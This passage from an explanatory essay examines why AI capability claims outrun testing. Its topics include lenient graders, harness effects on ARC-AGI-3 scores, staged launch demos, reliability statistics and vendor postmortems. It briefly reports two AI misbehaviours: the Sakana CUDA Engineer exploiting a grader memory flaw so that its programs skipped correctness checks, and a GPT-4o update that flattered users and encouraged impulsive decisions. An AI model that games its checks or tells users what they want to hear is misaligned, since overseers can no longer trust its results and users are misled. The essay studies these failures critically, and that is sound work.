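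A score of 40% on that test is therefore hardly evidence of any ability, but this doesn't mean that real agents' scores were 38 points too high. A real agent usually tries to do something, and may fail by making a change it shouldn't, which the grader does catch. Running an agent that does nothing is one of the better examples of a cheap check that would have exposed a serious fault.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues also criticised SWE-bench Verified for having too few test cases, which lets some incorrect fixes pass. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find this kind of fault because it examined failures.

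A lenient grader led directly to an overclaim about the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system writes programs for Nvidia chips, and Sakana said that these ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. Sakana had published the programs, and within about a day other people ran them and found that some of the speed-ups were false. One program with an advertised 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the ordinary code.

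Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the test software handled memory, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the correctness check. The company apologised and said it would revise its claims.

When a system searches for high scores, even a low rate of wrongly accepted programs can make most of its apparent successes false. Suppose it writes 1,000 programs, of which 10 are correct and really faster. If the grader accepts those 10 and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 990, there will be about 20 false successes, or two-thirds of the total. The false successes will also tend to have the fastest times, because a program that skips the work finishes sooner than one that does it. When the developer then advertises its fastest programs, most of them will be programs the grader should have rejected.

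This is good evidence for the direct reading. Sakana had no obvious reason to publish code that would disprove its own claim, so it probably believed the results. Rerunning the fastest programs with a separate correctness check would have caught the error before the announcement. Competitive pressure may still explain why nobody did this.

### One model in several harnesses

The software around a model, called a harness, can change its score as much as a faulty grader can, even when every question is sound. Several groups have run the same model on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with different harnesses, which is close to a controlled experiment.

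The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the benchmark as a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the model sees each screen as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

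ARC Prize has a public set of games, which anyone can practise on, and a semi-private set for official scores. It calls the second set semi-private because it has to send the games to developers' servers to test their models. The developers agree not to keep the data, but some could still leak over time.

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings that affect what the model retains. The first carried Sol's private reasoning over from one move to the next. Without it, Sol had access to its past actions and some short notes but not the plan behind its moves, so it had to work out the game again each time.

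The second setting determined how the harness handled a game record that grew too long. The official harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. If each cell takes one character, the record could hold only about 42 screens, and anything Sol had discovered before then would disappear. OpenAI's version instead used compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the game and continues from the summary. With both changes, Sol also wrote only about a sixth as much text.

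OpenAI didn't report a score for each change on its own, so its result doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games, which makes Sol look far below the average tester at 13.3% but fairly close at 38.3%.

Other harnesses raised scores much further. Zeng, Wang and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. Part of that may be luck, because the team used a higher effort setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Luck seems unlikely to explain most of the rise from 38% to 95%, but the team could also study the public games while building Schema, which may have raised the score too.

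ARC Prize compared the harnesses more carefully by running GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort. It calls its minimal, notes-only harness "Standard" and the one with retained reasoning and compaction the "Provider Adapter".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
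| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

ARC Prize's scores come from single runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The difference between harnesses is at least 35 points at every level of reasoning effort, which is too large to be chance. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. It may need the extra effort in the Standard harness mostly to recover what the software has deleted.

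At list prices, the comparison's 12 runs cost about $358,500 in total, and the cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize's published policy limits a run to $10,000, so it evidently made an exception.

### Which harness is fair

ARC Prize argues that comparing models requires giving all of them the same simple interface. It also wants to measure the model's own intelligence instead of the ingenuity of the people who built the software around it. The Decoder described a test in which such software, called a harness, made a high score almost useless for predicting how the model would handle a new game. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness made by hand for the benchmark, and the model scored 97.1% on a game that the harness had been built around and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

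OpenAI replied that the simple harness didn't test Sol as the company trains and sells it. Retained reasoning and compaction are also general features that any paying developer can switch on, and they contain no information about the games.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general settings that all customers can use. He saw a "potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but thought it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

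The human baseline gives OpenAI's position some further support. People who played the games could remember their reasoning from the previous move, so a harness that deletes the model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage to them. But the people had no computer to run code on, so a harness like Schema gives the model an advantage over them. ARC Prize says that results from a similar code-running harness reflect the model and its tools together.

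The right harness depends on the claim. The Provider Adapter score is more useful to customers who want to know what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, because those products use the same features, while the Standard score shows how well a model performs with only its own notes. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems the best solution.

OpenAI investigated the harness because it was puzzled by Sol's low scores. If a fault in the harness had tripled Sol's score instead of cutting it by two-thirds, OpenAI would have had less reason to look so closely.

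### Scores from different tests

Two correct scores can make a false comparison if they come from different test harnesses. In OpenAI's launch post, Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web (2026) repeated the two figures together in its launch coverage without mentioning the harness, and later acknowledged this in its article about the harness.

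Both scores come from the semi-private games, and the difference between them contains two changes:

99.9 − 7.8 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The first part compares two models in the same harness. The second compares Astra in two different harnesses, so about 40% of the apparent improvement over Sol came from changing the harness.

Both models could also be compared in the Provider Adapter, but that would need a score for Sol on the semi-private games with those features. OpenAI's two settings almost tripled Sol's score on the public games. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22%, and Astra's lead would be about 78 points. This is only a guess, because a harness doesn't help every model or every set of games equally. Either way, the overclaim concerned only the size of the improvement.

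OpenAI could have avoided this without more testing by putting Astra's 62.7%, which ARC Prize published on the day of the launch, next to Sol's 7.8%. The problem began with a difference in test software, but it belongs mostly to the wording gap described in the bug-fixing example.

A month earlier, The Decoder had reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models had played different games in different harnesses. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings. Opus 5's appears in the same column of ARC Prize's *Results* as Sol's official 7.8%, so it came from the semi-private games. On the same games in the official harness, Opus 5 led by 30.2% to 7.8%.

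Newer models have scored close to the maximum in the Provider Adapter, but not in the Standard harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the Standard scores that ARC Prize released in December, which can be compared with the highest scores in ARC Prize's results.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest score in ARC Prize's results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
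| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal confirms that the 100% and the 97.5% came from the Provider Adapter. Fable's 97.7% presumably did too, since it is far above Fable's Standard score.

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the Standard harness. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three models' scores is more than 30 points in the Standard harness but no more than 3 in the right-hand column, where there is little room left to improve. OpenAI and Anthropic could each truthfully announce that it had the best model on ARC-AGI-3 if it named the harness.

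## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves untested

A demonstration, such as a video of a robot folding a shirt, proves at most that the system succeeded once under the conditions shown. It usually leaves out the failures, which even a flawed benchmark counts. If a model solves 60 of 100 benchmark tasks, a reader knows that it missed 40.

For some claims, one success is enough. If a program finds a valid proof of a theorem, it doesn't need to find it again. But most product claims are about what will happen next time. Someone who watches an assistant book a flight wants to know whether it will also book theirs.

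### The odds of getting one good recording

If a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every try fails. For a system that succeeds 20% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its makers therefore have an 89% chance of getting a usable recording within ten tries.

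| Success rate per try | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A viewer who doesn't know how many tries a recorded demonstration took learns very little from it. Suppose a viewer thinks a system is equally likely to have a success rate of 20% or 90%. After watching it succeed live on its only try, the viewer should put the chance that the rate is 90% at 82%. If the makers had up to ten tries and showed a success, that chance is only 53%, barely above the initial 50%.

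Editing helps the makers further. A system that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time will complete all five in a row only 33% of the time. If the makers film the steps separately and allow three takes for each, they have a 96% chance of getting a successful take of every step.

The formula assumes that results vary by chance from one try to the next. If a system always fails at a task, more takes won't produce a success, but its makers can try other tasks and film one it completes.

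### What the makers can leave unfinished

Suppose a company records its assistant booking a direct flight from London to Rome. It can make the recording without doing most of the work that a product needs:

- **Unusual inputs.** The assistant may never have handled a flight that crosses the date line or a passenger with only one name.
- **Error recovery.** The airline's website may time out after taking the payment, and the assistant then has to find out whether the booking went through.
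- **Varied users.** The engineer in the recording knows how to phrase a request. Customers will leave out the date or change their minds halfway through.
- **Long runs.** The assistant may work for one booking but lose track of a trip with twelve.
- **Cost and delay.** Nobody minds if the recorded booking took 20 minutes and $15 of computing, because the company can cut the waiting from the video.

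A company may know that its assistant can't handle the tasks missing from a demonstration and stage the recording to hide this. It would then learn nothing new from more testing. Or the company may never have tried those tasks and wrongly assume that the assistant can do them, in which case testing could have corrected the claim. Only the second case supports the explanation that underinvestment causes overclaiming.

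Real cases often contain some of both. The best-known cases are famous because somebody exposed them, so they don't show how often demonstrations mislead.

### Two videos whose makers knew the limits

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through traffic. Its opening caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

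In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that the car in Tesla's self-driving video had followed a route mapped in advance and that drivers had intervened during test runs. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2023), the video showed abilities that the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and starting again at a green one. Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention. The car also hit a fence during testing, and Fortune (2023) noted that neither Tesla nor Musk ever mentioned this in the video or in public comments.

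Tesla's engineers knew the engineering was unfinished. The interventions and the crash were test results, and the company left them out. More testing would have produced more failures for the company to leave out, so this case doesn't support the underinvestment explanation.

Similarly, Google's December 2023 launch video for its Gemini model appeared to show Gemini chatting with someone in real time about what they were drawing and holding, including a blue duck. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, posted the video on X and said the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action".

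Google had given Gemini still images from the footage and typed prompts rather than video and speech, which the company confirmed after Bloomberg asked, according to BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The video's YouTube description said that Google had reduced the delay and shortened the answers. But Business Insider found this disclaimer only there, and not in Pichai's post, which drew more than 7 million views.

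Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video at a conference run by Fortune (2023), saying, "The video is completely real. All the prompts and the model responses are real." Her defense covers the model's answers but not the conversation the video appeared to show. The Decoder (2023) reported that the voice interaction did not exist, although later material from Google showed that Gemini could interpret the images.

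The people who made the video had chosen the still images and typed the prompts, so they knew without a test that the conversation wasn't real. Google described the method in a blog post published alongside the video, which made the discrepancy easy to find, and Bloomberg reported it within about a day. Tesla's viewers waited more than six years for sworn testimony about how its video was made.

### The freelance job in Devin's launch video

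In March 2024, the startup Cognition Labs introduced Devin, a coding agent that it called "the first AI software engineer". The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes the company's claim that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a site where customers hire freelancers. According to Futurism, Cognition also said in a video that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" there.

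The following month, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up an existing program, but Devin wrote code instead. The program's documentation already explained the setup. Devin also appeared to fix errors in files that weren't part of the original program, so it had probably created those files.

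Cognition chose the job and could read what the customer wanted. If it noticed that the result didn't match the request, it knowingly staged the video. If it didn't notice, someone had failed to do the most basic check, which was to compare the two. The recording doesn't show which happened.

The claim about messy tasks needs more evidence than one job, which can't show how often Devin would finish others. Cognition also cited a strong result on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, but fixing known bugs doesn't test whether an agent understands a customer's request. A trial on 20 randomly chosen Upwork jobs would have been more useful.

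Answer.AI, an outside group, later gave Devin a set of tasks, and Devin completed 15% of them, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. An agent with that success rate would have an 80% chance of completing at least one of ten jobs, and a launch video needs only one success. The agent could therefore produce an impressive recording and still fail most of the tasks customers gave it. Answer.AI tested a later version on different work, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how Devin would have done on Upwork in March 2024.

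This case somewhat supports the underinvestment explanation. A broader trial could have corrected Cognition's view of what Devin could do, though the company might have used the same video anyway.

### A browser that outsiders couldn't build

The coding company Cursor gave a much larger demonstration in January 2026. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, described how hundreds of AI agents worked together for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch". They wrote more than a million lines of code, which Cursor published with a short video of the browser displaying pages. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported that the post got over 6 million views.

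Two days after the launch, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the code, or turn it into a program that a computer can run, but the attempt stopped with 34 errors. The programmer then went back through the last 100 commits, or saved changes, and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor's automated checks were also failing, and its post didn't include build instructions or identify a version that worked.

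The critic went too far in suggesting that the browser had never compiled. Cursor's agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits might cover only six minutes of a week's work. The critic also guessed that the agents had never run the standard commands for finding compiler errors. But *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison's (2026) interview with the engineer behind the project, includes a log of the agents running one of those commands. That log came from a later run, so it doesn't show whether they used the commands in the first.

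Cursor repaired the public version within days. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed the new instructions and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. JavaScript, which most modern websites rely on, was still switched off. Willison was impressed anyway, and thought the obvious glitches showed that the agents hadn't just wrapped an existing browser engine.

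Some of the broken code resulted from Cursor's deliberate choice to accept a low, steady rate of errors. Lin explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when Cursor required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, with many agents trying to fix it at once. Lin concluded that a system that tolerates errors needs a separate "green" branch, a copy of the code that an agent regularly cleans up before release. Developers can skip this kind of engineering when they are building only a demonstration.

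Cursor knew that its code contained errors, but it seems not to have checked whether a stranger could build the browser, which it could have done by running the build once on a clean computer. The company also failed to check its claim that the browser was built "from scratch". The agents had used Taffy, an existing library that handles parts of page layout, and had brought in QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap. Lin attributed the extra libraries to an oversight in the instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents should write themselves. The project's files listed the libraries, so someone could have compared the list with the claim in a few minutes.

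This case supports the underinvestment explanation better than the other three do. Cursor published the code that exposed both problems, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had wanted to hide them. But only "from scratch" was clearly an overclaim. "Kind of works" was about right, and the missing build instructions made a real achievement look fake. With a little more engineering before the launch, Cursor could have made a more accurate and more convincing claim.

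The demonstration also lacked a comparison. Cursor concluded that adding more agents can get ambitious projects done, but it had only one group of agents build one browser, which can't show how much the extra agents helped. Later that month, embedding-shapes built a basic browser in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's, and used no outside libraries written in Rust, the language of both projects. A person guided that agent, and the two browsers have different features, so the comparison isn't fair. But it suggests that Cursor should have run a smaller team on the same task before crediting the number of agents.

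### Robots with a published success rate

Google DeepMind's robotics announcements in 2026 are more informative because they include failures. In July, the company presented Gemini Robotics 2, a model that controls robots. With one type of five-fingered hand, the humanoid robot Apollo succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Its success rate was 44% for tying a rubbish bag and 32% for a dustpan task. The company also admitted that work with several fingers remains challenging, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

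A robot that succeeds at screwing in a bulb 36% of the time has a 99% chance of doing it at least once in ten tries. Google DeepMind could have filmed one success and let viewers assume the robot could do it reliably.

Its next model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, meaning one that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the results. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, so the model still failed at sweeping almost half the time.

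The company also tried the model outside its laboratory, in Apollo 2 robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of a bin of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time and that the project is a proof of concept.

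Testing on a real line addresses part of the gap between tests and real use. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that their performance fell only slightly when they moved to the Mercedes lines, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. Cardenas has an interest in describing the drop as small and gave no figure for it, but the companies did at least check whether performance fell.

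凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the 96% success rate was based on, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be from about 80% to nearly 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

What the company counted as an attempt also matters. If the 96% applies to each bracket, and a set contains ten, the robots would complete only about 66% of sets without a mistake. If it applies to whole sets, they would complete 96%. A factory manager would need to know which figure is right, and whether the robots can notice a dropped bracket and pick it up.

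Still, the claim is narrow enough for the evidence to support it. Google DeepMind named the task and setting, gave a success rate, and didn't present the robots as ready to take over the job. No independent tester measured the 96%, but the company offers the model to robotics firms, which can try it on their own machines. Google DeepMind therefore has a reason to be careful, which it lacked when it showed the Gemini video to millions of people who couldn't repeat the test.

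### Whether viewers know they are watching a prototype

Companies often reply that a demonstration shows where a technology is going. Nobody thinks a carmaker is lying when it exhibits a concept car that it doesn't sell. Researchers also benefit from seeing early work, and they would see much less of it if every experiment had to be as robust as a product. This defence is reasonable if the company makes clear at the time that it is showing a prototype.

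Elluswamy testified that Tesla's video was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could get in 2016. Musk had reportedly told staff much the same. But the opening caption described the car in the present tense, as The Drive pointed out. If Tesla had wanted viewers to see a future product, it could have said so there at no extra cost.

Google's defence of the Gemini video has the same weakness. Google said it made the video to show the range of Gemini's abilities and inspire developers. But Pichai had invited people to see those abilities "in action", and the disclaimer about delays and shortened answers implied that everything else had happened as shown. This defence would be even weaker for Cognition, because its phrase "completed real jobs" describes something that has already happened.

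Cursor has a better case because it published the original post as research, and Lin told Willison that the team "never intended for it to be a production software or usable". The phrase "kind of works" also signaled that the browser was unfinished. But even an unfinished prototype can come with instructions for running it, and calling the project research doesn't make "from scratch" any more accurate.

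Google DeepMind said at the launch that the Mercedes project was a proof of concept. It had been similarly cautious about Gemini Robotics 2, calling it a milestone rather than the finish line, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Both announcements still got attention, and the 96% figure appeared in headlines.

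## How untested claims show up as unreliable products

The 96% success rate of Google DeepMind's robots at Mercedes-Benz is an average. Anyone who relies on a product every day also needs to know how likely it is to work every time.

### Success on average and success every time

Suppose an assistant books the right flight 90% of the time. If the bookings are independent, someone who uses it for eight trips has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting all eight right.

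*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of figure pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent tries at a task, averaged across tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is what matters for recording a demonstration. The flight assistant scores 43% on pass^8 and almost exactly 100% on pass@8.

Two systems with the same average success rate can differ widely on pass^k. If one agent has a 90% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass^8 is 43%. If another always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 10, its pass^8 is 90%.

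Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of their retail customer-service tasks on a single try and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. Current models do much better, but developers still have to measure pass^k because they can't calculate it from the average.

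If an agent succeeds on c of n tries at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With nine successes in ten tries, a random choice of eight tries avoids the one failure only 20% of the time, so the estimate for pass^8 is 20%. Estimates for single tasks jump around a lot, which is why they have to be averaged over many tasks. Each task also needs at least k tries, which means at least eight for pass^8.

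### How many clean runs a low failure rate needs

A developer can test a claim that its system fails less than 1% of the time by running it repeatedly and checking for failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/f, which statisticians call the rule of three. About 300 runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%.

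| Success rate to support | Chance of eight successes in a row at that rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | About 30 |
| 99% | 92% | About 300 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | About 30,000 |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support the 99% claim from about 300 to about 475. Even a system that is more reliable than claimed will often fail the test. An assistant that fails once in 200 runs, half the maximum failure rate the claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. By contrast, 100 tasks are enough to estimate a 90% average to within about 6 points, which is precise enough for a headline figure.

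At the average of $1.84 per attempt that Princeton's HAL project paid, 3,000 runs may cost only about $5,500. Collecting thousands of realistic tasks and grading them accurately is more expensive. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct bookings, a perfect assistant will appear to fail about 30 times in 3,000 runs, and someone will have to investigate each failure. Running the same 30 tasks 100 times each would take less work, but it would show only that the assistant is reliable on those 30 tasks.

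Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Each additional nine takes about as much work as the last, so getting from 99% to 99.9% is about as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. He had a flawless ride in a Waymo self-driving car around 2014 and thought the technology was close, but it still took many years. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

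This is a practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, and Karpathy applied it mainly to fields where failures have serious consequences. Patel objected that self-driving teams had to spend years on basic perception, whereas today's general models come with much of that understanding. Karpathy agreed that software can spread faster than cars but thought that language models still had many gaps.

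If Karpathy is right, each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same amount of work to build but ten times as many clean runs to verify as the one before. Verification then takes up a growing share of the cost of a reliable product, and a company that cuts back on it won't know how reliable its product is.

### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

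*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement of reliability. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

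Each model tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were. To measure whether outcomes were consistent, they averaged

(2p − 1)²

across tasks, where p is the share of the five tries that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1 on a task, and so does one that fails every time, because the measure is meant to be separate from ability. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

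Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when the researchers merely rephrased a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

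Newer models' stated confidence matched their actual success rates better, and they broke the airline's rules less often. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest did worse. Users who want to check only the doubtful answers need models that can do this.

Overall reliability rose slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues built the score. Most models were already near the maximum on two of its components, coping with broken tools and with changed formats, so those had little room to improve. This ceiling doesn't explain the low consistency between identical runs. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and it predates the strongest models of late 2026.

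In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including some of the same ones, on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with that score, so even the best model made at least one mistake in about one family in 13.

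Much of this drop occurs because small error rates compound. A model that answers 97% of questions correctly has only about an 89% chance of getting all four of four independent questions right, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a separate weakness.

Models also fail more often on the exam than they would on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who uses a model only for text should see fewer failures. A developer would overclaim only if it presented the single-try score as proof that its model could be trusted with any task a child can do.

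### Code that passes the tests but not the review

An answer can also pass a test every time and still be unusable. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose automated tests OpenAI audited. The research organisation hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 software projects, where they decide which changes to accept. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

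The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. Some of their rejections evidently reflect taste or inconsistency, so METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The adjusted approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores, and the unadjusted rates averaged 35 points below.

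Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of these problems. It also notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be different now.

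METR's study measures part of the use gap from the bug-fixing example. Readers who take a benchmark score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real bugs without help will be disappointed, because maintainers would accept its fixes for only about a third of the bugs. Human review is slow and expensive, so benchmarks use automated tests instead, which is one reason the gap stays hidden.

### An update that users liked too much

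Developers sometimes explain how a faulty product got through their checks. These accounts are unusually detailed, but they are self-reported and mostly cover mistakes that customers had already noticed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

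OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran before launching a model update. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, while safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Expert testers on the staff tried the model, and a small group of users got it in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions. The automated results were generally good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

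None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. OpenAI also suspects that the update's training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreement, made the problem worse.

A specific test would plausibly have caught the sycophancy, for example one in which users describe a bad plan and the grader checks whether the model endorses it. A larger A/B test would only have confirmed more precisely that people enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The company had also overruled a warning from its own testers, so the missing test was only part of the failure.

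The episode is weak evidence about overclaiming because OpenAI claimed little about the update. The company expected it to be subtle and did not announce it prominently.

### Bugs in the service around a model

In August and early September 2025, some of Anthropic's customers complained that Claude's answers had got worse, although the model hadn't changed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's own report, attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that deliver the model to customers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

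The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at its worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs affected different models on different dates, which made the complaints hard to connect. Anthropic announced fixes for all the bugs on 12 September, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

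Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. Its evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averaging makes this kind of fault even harder to detect. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate on affected requests from 90% to 80% and affects 16% of requests, as in the worst hour. The average falls by only 1.6 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the difference between runs before and after the bug has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

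Narrower checks would have worked better. A short program can flag characters that don't belong in an English answer, and Anthropic later added a check for unexpected characters. Another program could confirm that each request reaches the right kind of server. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck that there seemed to be no unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code. Hearn was judging only from what Anthropic had published, but his criticism fits these bugs because they called for conventional software engineering more than larger evaluations.

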